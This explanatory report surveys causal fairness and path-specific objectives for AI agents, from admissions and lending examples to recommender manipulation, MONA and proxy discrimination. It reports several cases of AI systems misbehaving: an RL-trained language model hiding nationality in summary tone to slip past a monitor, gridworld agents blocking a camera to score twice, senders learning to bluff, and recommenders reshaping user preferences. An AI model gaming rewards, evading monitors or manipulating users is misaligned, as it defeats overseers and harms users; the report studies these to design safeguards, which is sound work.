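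Any test that uses only those three quantities gives both lenders the same result. Independence, separation and sufficiency are all such tests, and both lenders satisfy sufficiency but violate the other two. Enforcing separation also has opposite effects on them. The first lender has to stop using group membership, which seems right. The second has to start using it, with a score of W − A that marks down applicants from the richer group relative to equally wealthy applicants from the poorer one. More data alone doesn't settle the matter. An auditor with group, record and wealth in one dataset could find that wealth equals the sum of the other two, but that pattern fits both causal stories. To tell the lenders apart, the auditor also has to know or assume what causes what.

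Logs of an agent's behaviour have the same limitation, though the designers of an agent are better placed than the auditor. Nobody can assign applicants a race at random, but a recommender's designers can vary the articles and watch what happens to readers. Experiments can therefore show whether the agent influences a variable. Finding out how much of its reward comes through that influence is harder. (This is an inference from the lending example, and the second half of it turns out to be a theorem.)

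### Following one path through a graph

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) defines the causal alternatives with an example from college admissions. In its graph, an applicant's race affects educational opportunity. Opportunity affects academic preparation, which affects the admissions test score. Opportunity also affects the score directly, for instance through access to test coaching. The committee sees only race and score. Graduation depends on preparation and on whether the college admits the applicant.

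Counterfactual fairness would require here that changing applicants' race, with all its consequences, leave their chance of admission as it was.

A committee may find this too broad. It might accept that race affects admission through preparation, since preparation is what the college wants to select for, and object only to the path race → opportunity → score → decision, which reflects coaching and any cultural bias in the test. Path-specific fairness lets the committee pick. For an applicant of race a, the calculation goes as follows:

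1. Work out the opportunity the applicant would have had with race a′.
2. Leave preparation at its actual value.
3. Recompute the score from the new opportunity and the actual preparation.
4. Recompute the decision from the new score and the actual race.

The rule is fair along this path if, among applicants with the same observed characteristics, the share admitted in step 4 equals the share actually admitted. Suppose better schooling adds 100 points through preparation and 50 through coaching. An applicant who scored 500 without it would have scored 650 with it. The path-specific calculation adds only the 50 points from coaching, which gives 550, so the committee has to ignore those 50 points but may still count the 100 from preparation. If the committee selects all the paths, the requirement becomes counterfactual fairness.

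Blocking a path completely can leave very little information to base decisions on. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that in their example a counterfactually fair college must admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. Suppose the highest chance of admission for any kind of applicant is p. With a different race, an applicant with that chance might have had any score, and the average chance over those scores must still be p. Since no chance exceeds p, every score in the other group must have a chance of exactly p. The same comparison in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group must also have a chance of p. They report the same result when only the path through opportunity and score is blocked, and they show that some unconstrained policy would give the college both more graduates and more diversity. If the application also listed age, and age were unrelated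 to race, the college could select on age but nothing else.

The proof assumes that race affects different people's scores differently. If changing race moved everybody's score by the same number of points, the college could set two cutoffs that many points apart and be counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely in practice. They also acknowledge an old dispute about what it means to change a person's race. Some studies avoid this dispute by changing only what the decision maker perceives, such as the name on a job application.

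### Path-specific objectives for agents

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined path-specific effects in 2001. The fairness researchers use his definition, and so do Farquhar and colleagues in their method for agents, which keeps the split of the state into a robust part s and a delicate part z. A variable can be delicate because it is hard to say what value it should have, but there are other reasons too. For example, the law may forbid a trading agent to manipulate a market price, and a judge is supposed to apply the law without weighing the political results.

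To evaluate an action a, the method takes three steps:

1. Choose a default action ā, and assume that the agent will follow its expected policy afterwards.
2. Predict the course that z would take after ā.
3. Predict the return from a, letting s respond to a as usual but making z follow the course from step 2.

The agent then picks the action with the highest value of

E[return after a, with z on the course it would take after ā].

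Strictly, the path-specific effect is this quantity minus the expected return of the default action, but that return is the same for every a, so subtracting it never changes the choice.

The method deletes the causal graph's arrows from actions and from s to later values of z. It deletes those from s because an agent could otherwise change s in order to change z. It keeps the arrows out of z, so a recommender can still offer football news to football fans, but its objective does not reward it for creating more football fans.

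This removes the instrumental control incentive over z, because the first arrow in the path from the agent's action through z to its utility has been removed. The incentive is also absent under the formal definition. In the modified model z is the same whatever the agent does, so replacing its value with the one it would have under another action never changes the expected utility. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for all environments of the form they describe, though the proof does not rule out side effects.

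In the ice-cream example, the method evaluates each plan with the person standing on the short path. Pushing them into the river then opens nothing up, so the agent takes the long path, with a return of 1 and no push. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time. Now and then it pushed the person in by accident and then made use of the opening, which raised its average return to 1.43. They count this flexibility as an advantage. The same indifference means that the objective gives the agent no reason to be careful near the riverbank, or to help anyone out of the water. (That is an inference from the definition.)

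The match with fairness is close here, because both methods rest on the same piece of mathematics, but they use it differently. Path-specific fairness requires that the objectionable path carry no effect on the decision. A path-specific objective lets the effect happen and makes it worthless to the agent. An auditor who confirms the first has learned something about outcomes, whereas an auditor who confirms the second has learned only about what training encourages. (This comparison is an inference from the two definitions.)

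### What experiments cannot measure

Experiments can measure a path-specific effect over a single step but not over several. Suppose that today's articles make a user more loyal. Loyalty belongs to s, and a loyal user visits more often, which is a legitimate source of clicks. More visits also change the user's tastes, which belong to z, and the changed tastes lead to more clicks. To count only the clicks that come directly from more visits, the designer has to combine the visits the user would make after becoming loyal with the tastes the same user would have without becoming loyal. No experiment can put one person in both conditions. A theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl identifies the obstacle as a variable that affects the outcome through one route that counts and another that doesn't.

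Educational opportunity has the same position in the admissions graph. In the calculation above, the test score depends on its changed value while preparation depends on its actual value, and no applicant has both values. The theorem therefore also applies to the coaching path, so the difficulty arises in both fields. This application to the admissions graph is this report's own. Nilforoshan and colleagues call estimating such effects daunting even without a constraint.

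A simulator gets around the problem, since the designer can run both versions of events and splice them together. For real users, the designer needs assumptions that experiments can't confirm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to approximate the default course of z:

- Simulate what z would do under a trusted default policy. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good model of the whole system.
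- Write down a rule for how z tends to change by itself.
- Freeze z at its present or initial value, which is reasonable if z changes slowly.

A poor approximation does not bring the incentive back. As long as the agent can't affect the estimate, no path runs from its action through z to its reward. But the agent will do its job less well, because it will choose articles for tastes the user doesn't have.

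A path-specific objective, like an influence penalty, requires someone to choose a default, but a bad choice causes a different problem. Penalizing any departure from a user's initial tastes gives the agent an incentive to keep those tastes from changing. A path-specific objective that holds tastes fixed at their initial values doesn't create that incentive, but the agent will keep serving those initial tastes even after the user's actual tastes have changed.

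### Earlier proposals in the same scheme

Several earlier proposals differ mainly in which variable they treat as delicate and what they substitute for it, so Farquhar and colleagues bring them into one framework.

| Proposal | Delicate variable | What replaces it when the agent's actions are scored |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | A model of the preferences at one fixed time |
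| Current-reward optimization | The agent's reward function | The present reward function, even for judging future states |
| Counterfactual reward | The agent's reward function | The reward function that a default policy would have led to |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces the reward | Feedback on a different action, drawn from the same policy |

In decoupled approval, a supervisor rates one action while the agent carries out another. If the action the agent carries out corrupts the rating, the corrupted rating still applies only to the rated action, so the agent doesn't learn to corrupt ratings.

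The frozen preference model rewards a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Agent Incentives* that the model has to predict whether the original user would click. If its training data come from people who have already scrolled through a hundred other posts, its predictions include the effects of those posts, and the incentive to influence users returns through the data. They suggest training the model on posts offered one at a time.

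Counterfactual reward is related to a stricter requirement that agents which learn their reward function as they go should have an uninfluenceable learning process. The result of such a process depends on facts about the environment, not on the agent's actions. Farquhar and colleagues mainly object that all of this earlier work relied on an unstated assumption about the delicate variable, an assumption that their own experiment reveals.

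### A recommender that drifts anyway

The experiment runs twenty parallel copies of the simulated recommender described earlier, each with its own users. Each copy is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks, and every ten steps the experiment overwrites the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection creates the pressure to manipulate, because a system whose users have become predictable gets more clicks and so avoids being overwritten.

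The path-specific versions change only the score used for selection. Their score counts the clicks that users would have made if their preferences had followed a default course. One version freezes preferences at the start, another simulates them under random recommendations, and a third assumes that each type of user grows slightly fonder of its favourite topic at every step.

Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, measured as the angle between users' starting tastes and their current ones. The version with simulated random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. User loyalty changed about as much as before, which was the intended result because the designers had classed loyalty as robust.

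For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues ran an older method that moves each system to a new set of users at every step, so that it can't benefit from its influence on earlier users. At first this method looked better than any other, but only because it slowed learning. Later it made the systems more accurate, and preferences eventually drifted further.

None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations cause some drift in this simulation, and a good recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics. Part of the drift is therefore a by-product of good service, and removing the incentive to manipulate cannot prevent that part. The researchers also could not determine whether the remaining drift is harmful, because they don't know which preferences the users ought to have.

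### Stability

Making influence worthless is therefore enough only for a stable variable, one that undirected actions rarely harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but stays shut if a person fumbles with it all day or uses it as a mallet. They also borrow a distinction from computer security between protecting against accidents and protecting against intruders. A website that makes users type out a phrase before deleting their work protects only against accidents. A path-specific objective helps prevent deliberate damage but not accidental damage.

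They think stability is plausible for the hardware that computes an agent's reward, which engineers can isolate, and for political beliefs, which already withstand pressure from many sides. One bad example is enough to show that a variable is unstable, whereas any claim that one is stable has to be empirical and a matter of degree. And there are easy ways for it to fail. If the content that interests a user most, given their present views, also happens to radicalize them, a recommender with a path-specific objective will show it to them for the interest alone. (A delicate variable can move in step with the reward like this even when it is no longer a means to it.)

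Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make a more general case against relying on default preferences. Their model is a decision problem in which a person's reward function can change, partly because of what the AI does. They put Farquhar and colleagues' method in a family of objectives that judge each step by the preferences the person would have had without the AI:

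sum over steps t of E[reward of step t, judged by the preferences at t under inaction]

One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he never pursues it. An assistant that serves the ambition will talk him into it, and once he is a poet he hates the life. Serving his original preferences changes them. Freezing his preferences at the start doesn't help, because they already include the ambition. In a second example, a man already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what he likes. If he later loses interest, the optimal policy under frozen preferences is to draw him back in.

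Whether these systems have an "incentive" to influence people depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective has one if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently than they would under inaction. They acknowledge that freezing preferences removes the "direct" incentive, which is roughly the one that causal diagrams detect. The poet's case is therefore consistent with the theorem about path-specific objectives. Stability fails there in the worst way, because the harm comes from doing the job well, and a designer who checked only for control incentives would have missed it.

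The obvious remedy is to forbid the change itself. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that allows only policies under which preferences take exactly their natural course. In most of their examples, the only policy that survives is to do nothing. This resembles the admissions lottery. In both cases, a constraint that requires zero effect along a path leaves a decision maker that can use almost none of what it knows. (Each result comes from its own paper's examples, and the comparison is an inference.)

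Preferences may not even have a natural course of development. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form many of their preferences through the tools and institutions they deal with, so any system they use regularly will shape what they want. Even asking people what they prefer can influence their answers. In a well-known experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when its results were given as survival rates than as death rates. If that is typical, a frozen preference model starts from answers partly shaped by the questions. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop, for instance so that people's values stay coherent and people endorse the changes on reflection.

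Their evidence counts against treating any default as neutral. It counts less against path-specific objectives themselves, because these need a default that the agent cannot affect, and an arbitrary default can meet that condition. The alternative also has a drawback, because somebody would have to decide which changes in a person's values are good, the judgement designers were trying to avoid when they classed preferences as delicate.

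### When one path carries both lies and lessons

In the cases discussed so far, the objectionable influence has had its own path, but it often shares a path with influence that everybody wants. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games where one player sends a signal and another responds.

In the first game, the sender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and can defend or retreat. The other player sees that choice and decides whether to attack, wanting to attack only a weak sender. A weak sender does better by bluffing, because defending deters an attack and earns 2, whereas retreating invites one and earns 1. Ordinary training taught the sender to bluff. Cutting the path from its choice to the other player's decision left only its direct preference for retreating when weak, and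 it learned to be honest.

In the second game, the sender knows a number and the other player has to guess it. The sender normally gets a reward when the guess is right, but a tenth of the time it can get a larger one by misleading the guesser. All of its reward depends on the guess, so when the researchers cut the path from message to guess, every message brought the same reward, true or false. The sender stopped deceiving because it stopped learning anything.

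Honest reports and lies reach the guesser through the same arrow, so no choice of arrows to block can separate them. The admissions committee could separate coaching from preparation only because its graph had a variable for each. A designer could similarly add separate variables for true and false beliefs, but would then have to measure people's beliefs and know which of them are true. This remedy is an inference, and nobody appears to have tested it. The problem extends beyond toy games to tutors and therapy chatbots, which are useful because they change what people think. A path-specific objective that treated people's beliefs as protected would remove the reward for changing them.

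Sahbane and colleagues had more success with shielding, which checks each candidate policy for deception, using a formal definition, and accepts only policies that pass. The sender then learned the best honest policy in both games. But the check went through every possible situation, and the method has to start from a policy known to be safe. Neither an exhaustive check nor such a policy is likely to be available for a large system.

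### Cutting off the future instead

The main successor to path-specific objectives drops the list of delicate variables. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent so that no action earns credit for anything that happens after it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by the present reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA judges it by

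present reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The same graphical test as before shows that the agent has no control incentive over any later state or reward. It does have one over the approval itself, so it may still learn to talk the overseer round.

In one experiment on fairness, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reviews loan applications that include the applicant's nationality. It first rewrites each application without the nationality, while a monitor penalizes any mention of it, and then decides from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

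With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor caught almost nothing. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications, the applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When she was English, it described her margin as thin and in need of careful consideration. The researchers then changed only the nationality on applications, and the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that nationality was driving its decisions. The model trained with MONA passed this test and scored about as well as anyone can without knowing the nationality. Its reward for writing the summary did not depend on the accuracy of the later decision, so it gained nothing by hinting at nationality.

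This directly shows that an incentive method can enforce a fairness constraint where a monitor fails. The method worked because the illegitimate route ran through a later step. MONA does nothing to prevent misbehaviour that is rewarded within one step, such as a coding agent writing the expected test answers straight into its program.

In a variant of the loan experiment, the hints returned when approval came from a frozen copy of the model. The researchers had the copy finish each episode and used the resulting score as approval for the summary, a method they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The agent couldn't coordinate with its future self, but the frozen copy also responded to tone, so a slanted summary led to a better decision and earned more approval. Replacing one variable had left open another path from the summary to the reward. The researchers conclude that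 approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer and never on how it turns out, which means that the agent won't discover good strategies that the overseer can't recognize in advance.

Real overseers are also imperfect, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a first attempt to measure how much that matters. It uses a gridworld from the MONA project in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. In the project's published results, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of the resulting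 agents never cheated either, but it did the job only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, so its poor performance may be due to short training rather than learned approval. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence that learned approval prevents it, since an agent that can barely push one box into the hole is unlikely to have learned to block the camera and push in two.

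## Why do proxies defeat the protection of a single variable?

In the loan experiment above, Gemini's summaries left out each applicant's nationality but conveyed it through their tone. An organisation that deletes a protected attribute from its data, a practice researchers call fairness through unawareness, faces a milder version of this problem. *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (2025) describes the practice as a naive first approach because the remaining features may predict the attribute, so the model's decisions can still correlate with it.

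If the other features determine the protected attribute exactly, deleting the attribute makes no difference to what a model can compute. Suppose z = g(x), where z is the attribute, x is the other features and g is some function. Any rule f(x, z) can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which does not use z. Real data usually encode sex or race only partially, which creates a different problem, and some of the harm falls on the people the constraint is meant to protect.

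### Hair length in place of sex

Some methods go further than deleting the protected attribute. They use it during training to push the model towards equal outcomes, but withhold it when the model makes decisions. In hiring, the aim is to select men and women at the same rate without giving the model anyone's sex as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tested one such method on invented hiring records.

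They generated 2,000 applicants, about half of them women, and trained on 70% of the records. Women had 5 years of work experience on average and men had 11. Past hiring depended on experience alone, with an applicant's chance of being hired passing 50% at 10.2 years and reaching 99% at 12. Each record also listed hair length, and women had longer hair on average.

An ordinary model hired by experience and chose far more men than women. The parity method nearly equalized the rates, hiring women at about 105% of the men's rate, but it did so by giving weight to hair length. Because their hair was short, several women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have had under the old practice. Several men with too little experience to be hired otherwise got jobs because they had long hair.

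The arithmetic leaves the method little choice. It fits a score that adds up experience and hair length, each with a weight, and it limits the correlation between the score and sex. Men have a six-year lead in experience, and hair is the only other thing in the data that can offset it. In the published distributions, hair length averages 17.5 units in the long-haired group and 7.8 in the other, so men and women get the same average score if each unit of hair counts as roughly 0.6 years of experience. On that scale a woman with 12 years and hair of 2 units scores about 13, while a woman with 5 years and average hair scores about 16. (These weights come from the averages and are not the ones the method actually fitted.)

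Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, because nobody would knowingly give a hiring model hair length. Men and women had got in at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added discrimination by turning a quarter of the women's acceptances in the data into rejections. The other features predicted sex only weakly. Given one man and one woman, a model could tell which was which 59% of the time, against 50% by chance. The parity method still used that signal. It turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of five women whose other features resembled men's.

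*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes who gains and who loses in such a case. The subfield an applicant wants to study helps predict sex, so a blind parity method favours applicants in human-computer interaction, which has more women, over applicants in machine learning. Women in the subfields with the fewest women are put at a disadvantage, and future applicants learn to avoid those subfields.

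### Why separate cutoffs do at least as well

Lipton and colleagues also prove that the blind method can't beat a simple alternative that does look at the attribute. Let p be the chance that an applicant is qualified, given all the features and the group, and let d be 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The accuracy of a rule is then

a constant + 2 · E[d · (p − ½)].

Suppose the rule has to accept 30% of the men and 30% of the women. The formula is largest when the rule accepts the 30% of each group with the highest p, so the best rule ranks applicants within each group and sets a separate cutoff for each. A blind rule with the same acceptance rates can match this only by making the same decisions. Otherwise it rejects someone with a higher p and accepts someone in the same group with a lower one, which reduces accuracy.

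The proof takes p as known, but a real system has to estimate it, often from data with few examples of one group. In the admissions data, separate cutoffs had only a small advantage at equal accuracy, with women's acceptance rate reaching 78.3% of men's, compared with 77.6% under the blind method. The blind method could get no higher than that, while separate cutoffs could reach about 100% by losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy. On a public income dataset, the blind method left women's rate of favourable predictions at 29% of men's, and separate cutoffs raised it to 53% at the same accuracy. Part of these differences probably comes from the particular blind method, which relies on an approximation, rather than from blindness itself.

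Separate cutoffs openly treat men and women differently, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the legality of such rules is disputed. But they doubt that the blind method deserves better legal treatment, because when other features redundantly encode sex, it can reproduce any rule that uses sex openly. The blind method also gives developers an incentive to add features that predict sex and nothing else.

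### Blind rules that equalize outcomes have to estimate the attribute

Hair length might look like a quirk of one algorithm. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, show that it isn't. Building on an earlier proof, they work out the most accurate yes-or-no rule that satisfies independence without seeing the attribute, for two groups and under a mild continuity assumption. It accepts an applicant with features x when

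η(x) ≥ y + κ · Δ(x).

Here η(x) is the chance that the applicant is qualified, judged from x alone, and y is the ordinary cutoff. The number κ is whatever makes the acceptance rates equal. The last term is, up to a constant,

Δ(x) = P(group 1 | x) / p₁ − P(group 2 | x) / p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of all applicants. In other words, Δ(x) is an estimate of the attribute that the rule isn't allowed to see.

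Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, the ordinary cutoff is 0.5 and κ = 0.1. If an applicant's features suggest a 90% chance of being male, Δ is 0.9/0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 1.6 and the cutoff rises to 0.66. If they suggest a 10% chance, it falls to 0.34. The cutoff depends on these features rather than the applicant's actual sex, so a woman with a typically male record faces the higher cutoff and a man with a typically female record faces the lower one. Hair length has no bearing on who is qualified, but it still affects the decision, entirely through Δ.

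When the model predicts a number, such as a salary, no formula this simple exists, but Divol and Gaucher prove that the best prediction still depends on x only through η and Δ. They also prove that the harm within groups is unavoidable if the unconstrained predictions differ between the groups and no one's features reveal their group for certain. Every blind prediction rule that satisfies independence must then reverse the order of at least one pair of people from the same group or give them the same score.

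Suppose a rule that doesn't see the protected attribute kept applicants within each group in the order of their unconstrained predictions. Its scores would then determine those predictions, and would do so the same way in both groups because every kind of applicant occurs in both. The scores have the same distribution in the two groups by assumption, so the unconstrained predictions would too, and there would have been nothing to correct. A rule that sees the attribute avoids this because it can convert scores differently for each group.

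*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the result for yes-or-no decisions to several protected attributes and to constraints that allow some disparity. The optimal rule still shifts the cutoff by a weighted sum of the probabilities that the applicant belongs to each group.

An influence penalty is a price and not a strict constraint, so the closest relative in fairness is a penalty on disparity. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, derive the best blind predictions under such a penalty, for any weight λ. With one natural measure of disparity, the solution pairs each person who looks more like group 1 with someone who looks more like group 2, and moves their predictions towards each other. If h₁ and h₂ are the unconstrained predictions, and d₁ and d₂ the two values of Δ, the first person's prediction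 moves by

λ|d₁|(h₂ − h₁) / (1 + λ(|d₁| + |d₂|)).

The correction grows with |d₁|, so it is larger for people whose features point more clearly to a group. This holds at any λ above zero, so even a small penalty uses the estimate slightly. The optimal rule needs the probabilities of group membership. Guessing each person's group and applying that group's correction generally fails to equalize the predictions, as Generali Lince and colleagues also show.

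None of these theorems is about agents, whose actions change the data. They do suggest something about penalties in general: once a designer penalizes dependence on a variable, anything that predicts the variable becomes useful to the system, including features that were useless for the original task. (The extension to agents is an inference.)

### Proxies made of several parts

An auditor might respond by looking for the proxy and removing it. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define what to look for. A proxy is a part of the model that is both associated with the protected attribute and influential on the output. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, a part can include any fraction of each term:

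P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1.

The X's are the inputs and the β's are their weights. Association is the squared correlation between P and the attribute, and influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's output. P counts as a proxy if it exceeds a chosen threshold on both.

The fractions are there because checking one input at a time can miss a proxy. In one illustration, the first input has a lot of influence but too little association, and the second is strongly associated but has too little influence. Neither is a proxy, yet 70% of the first term plus all of the second passes the thresholds for both influence and association. In a more extreme case, one input is the attribute plus some noise and the other is the attribute minus the same noise, where the noise has the same variance as the attribute. Each input alone has a squared correlation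 of 0.5 with the attribute, but their average reproduces it exactly.

Equal outcomes don't prove that a model is free of proxies. Yeom and colleagues imagine a police department with a racially biased risk model that tries to repair it by lowering the scores of some members of the disadvantaged race until the group averages match. The biased part of the model still affects everyone whose score the department left alone. Yeom and colleagues' search finds such parts efficiently, but only because a linear model has a known, fixed set of parts.

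### When supplying the attribute helps

Lipton's case had a disparity in the records and a constraint meant to remove it. A model can also add disparity. Ashurst and colleagues measure this introduced disparity as the size of the gap between groups in the predictions minus the size of the gap in the true outcomes. In their maths-and-statistics example from the opening section, the gap is 0.012 in the outcomes and 0.6 in the predictions, so the introduced disparity is 0.588.

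This happens because the training objective rewards only correct pass-or-fail guesses. If the model instead outputs a probability and training penalizes the squared error, the best outputs are 0.51 for maths and 0.49 for statistics, and the gap between men and women returns to 0.012.

Changing the objective isn't always enough. In another of their examples, a model predicts how students will do in the final test of a music course. The final test is fair to men and women, but the model's only input is the result of an earlier test that isn't. Half of each sex has high aptitude. All the high-aptitude men pass the early test, but only 90% of the high-aptitude women do. Low-aptitude students of either sex pass it 5% of the time. A woman who fails the early test is therefore more likely to do well in the final test than a man who fails it, but the model has to give them the same score because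 it uses only the early result. Men and women do equally well in the final test, but the model's average predictions for them differ by 0.04.

The gap disappears when sex is an input. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this holds for a class of training losses they call P-admissible, for which the best output is the expected outcome given the inputs. Mean squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss for models that output probabilities, are both P-admissible. The result follows because if a model outputs the expected outcome given its inputs, and the protected attribute is one of them, then its average prediction for each group equals that group's average outcome.

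The result has several limits:

- It protects group averages and not individuals. In the music example, women who failed the early test rise from about 0.10 to 0.14, but women who passed slip from 0.905 to 0.903.
- It doesn't survive a hard cutoff. If the school accepts everyone above 0.5, it is back to pass-or-fail predictions. Accepting each student with the predicted probability would preserve the result.
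- It reproduces whatever gap the outcomes contain, so it helps only if those outcomes are fair.

The second limit probably matters for agents too. A recommender that always shows the article with the highest expected reward turns a 51% chance of a click against 49% into an all-or-nothing choice, whatever loss trained its click predictor. (This is an inference.)

Dividing a model's behaviour into fair and unfair paths can also miss bias that acts through a proxy. In one example, human reviewers score job applications. They give maths and statistics degrees 5 points each, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and women 80% of the statisticians. A model that sees only the degree, trained to minimise squared error, gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The model has no direct path from sex to score, and selecting on degrees looks legitimate,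 but the reviewers' bias now affects scores through the degree. The overall gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, so a check of that gap alone would show an improvement.

Ashurst and colleagues warn that any training method that suppresses an effect along one path risks moving it to a path that people consider fair. A path-specific objective for an agent also cuts some paths and leaves others, so the warning seems to apply to it too, although their proofs cover only predictive models.

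### A player who learns about maces

In a mobile game, for example, a proxy can undo this protection. An AI system picks each new player's first opponent, and its reward is the money players spend on equipment. One profitable trick is to match the newcomer with a much better player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, credits the weapon for the opponent's win, and buys one.

The company wants to protect players' item rankings, meaning their opinions of how good each weapon is. It therefore scores each possible opponent by what the newcomer would buy afterwards if the match had not changed those rankings. This applies the previous section's frozen preference model to shopping.

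Suppose first that the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy, expensive one that is no better. The newcomer learns that swords are useful from losing to either opponent. The flashy sword also distorts the rankings, but the system has to ignore that effect. It predicts that the newcomer will buy a plain sword in both cases, so it has no incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy sword, and the protection works.

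Suppose the expensive weapon is now a mace, which costs $10 and is again no better than the $2 sword. Losing to someone with a mace distorts the rankings, but it also shows the newcomer how to fight with a mace. Gameplay knowledge isn't protected, since a first match is meant to teach the game, but the rankings and that knowledge have changed together in every match ever played. We can compare two ways of predicting what a player will spend.

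| Opponent's weapon | Rankings used | Knowledge | In the data? | Predictor A: rankings decide | Predictor B: knowledge decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Original | Swords | Always | $2 | $2 |
| Mace | Distorted | Maces | Always | $10 | $10 |
| Mace | Original | Maces | Never | $2 | $10 |

Both predictors fit the data perfectly, and no number of additional matches of the same kind would distinguish them. But the company's rule depends on the last row. Under predictor A, the mace opponent brings in no more than the sword opponent, so the manipulation stops. Under predictor B, the system still predicts $10, so it keeps sending newcomers to lose against maces, exactly as it would with no protection. Knowledge has become a proxy for the rankings, just as hair length was for sex.

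A learned predictor might lean towards B, because even one that ignored the rankings would associate knowing about maces with higher spending. Giving the predictor the rankings and then holding them fixed may weaken that association, but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

A few exceptions in the data could make matters worse. Perhaps one player in ten thousand is an artist who buys the mace for its looks, regardless of which weapon is stronger. This player's rankings never moved, so the artist's record fills the empty row, and the system may treat every player like the artist.

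Supplying the protected variable does not help here, though it did in the music example. There, men and women both passed and failed the early test, so the model could learn what each result meant for each sex. The game's predictor already has the rankings as an input, but they never vary separately from knowledge. The proof of Ashurst and colleagues concerns averages over cases that occur, and the frozen preference model asks about one that doesn't. (This comparison is an inference.)

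### Does the example refute the incentive theorems?

The example is consistent with the proof that freezing a variable removes the instrumental control incentive over it, because the proof does not exclude side effects. Carey and colleagues added "instrumental" to the concept's name for this reason.

For the player, this is not much of a defence. The term "side effect" usually suggests occasional, undirected harm, like a robot bumping into a vase, but the game's system always picks the opponent that a deliberate manipulator would pick.

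It also matters whether predictor B is wrong or right. If players really buy according to their rankings, B is a mistake, and the theorem doesn't cover it because the theorem assumes a correct model of what causes what. But players who have learned to use a mace might sensibly prefer to buy one. B would then be correct, the extra $8 would arrive by a route that the designers had permitted, and the rankings would be distorted along the way. A better predictor would fix only the first of these. (The distinction is an inference from the example.)

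Another response is to hold gameplay knowledge at its original level as well, which closes the mace route. But an opponent might also win the match and take everything the newcomer owns, forcing the newcomer to buy replacements without any change in rankings or knowledge. The designers could add possessions to the list and then look for the next route. Each addition also removes a legitimate way of choosing good opponents, and at some point the company might as well pick opponents at random, which is close to where the admissions committee ended up.

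A designer can't tell from a causal graph whether the list of proxies is complete. Any chain of variables can be drawn as a single arrow, so a graph with one arrow from opponent to purchases is a correct picture of the game, even though it leaves out knowledge and possessions. The number of proxies a designer sees depends on how detailed the graph is.

Freezing a variable can still do a lot of good. Suppose a website shows a user five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Users click a cat post half the time. They click a first panda post only 40% of the time, but doing so makes them fond enough of pandas to click every later one. Five panda posts therefore bring an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, while five cat posts bring about 0.97. A system that maximizes clicks will show pandas and change people's tastes. If its predictions must treat tastes as fixed,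 the predicted total for pandas is only 0.66 clicks, and it will show cats.

The method is therefore better described as suppressing the incentive than as removing the influence. A real site would also have to infer each user's original tastes, and doing so by pooling the clicks of many similar users mixes tastes from before and after the site's influence.

### What would separate the two predictors?

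The company needs cases in which either rankings or knowledge changes, but not both. It could give some randomly chosen players a tutorial on fighting with a mace, with no defeat and no praise for the weapon, and see what they buy. If they spend $2, predictor B is wrong. It could also show other players an advertisement that exaggerates the mace's power but teaches them nothing about using it. Both experiments assume that the company can measure rankings and knowledge separately, and the first also assumes that the tutorial doesn't change rankings. These assumptions are hard to check because both variables are in players' heads.

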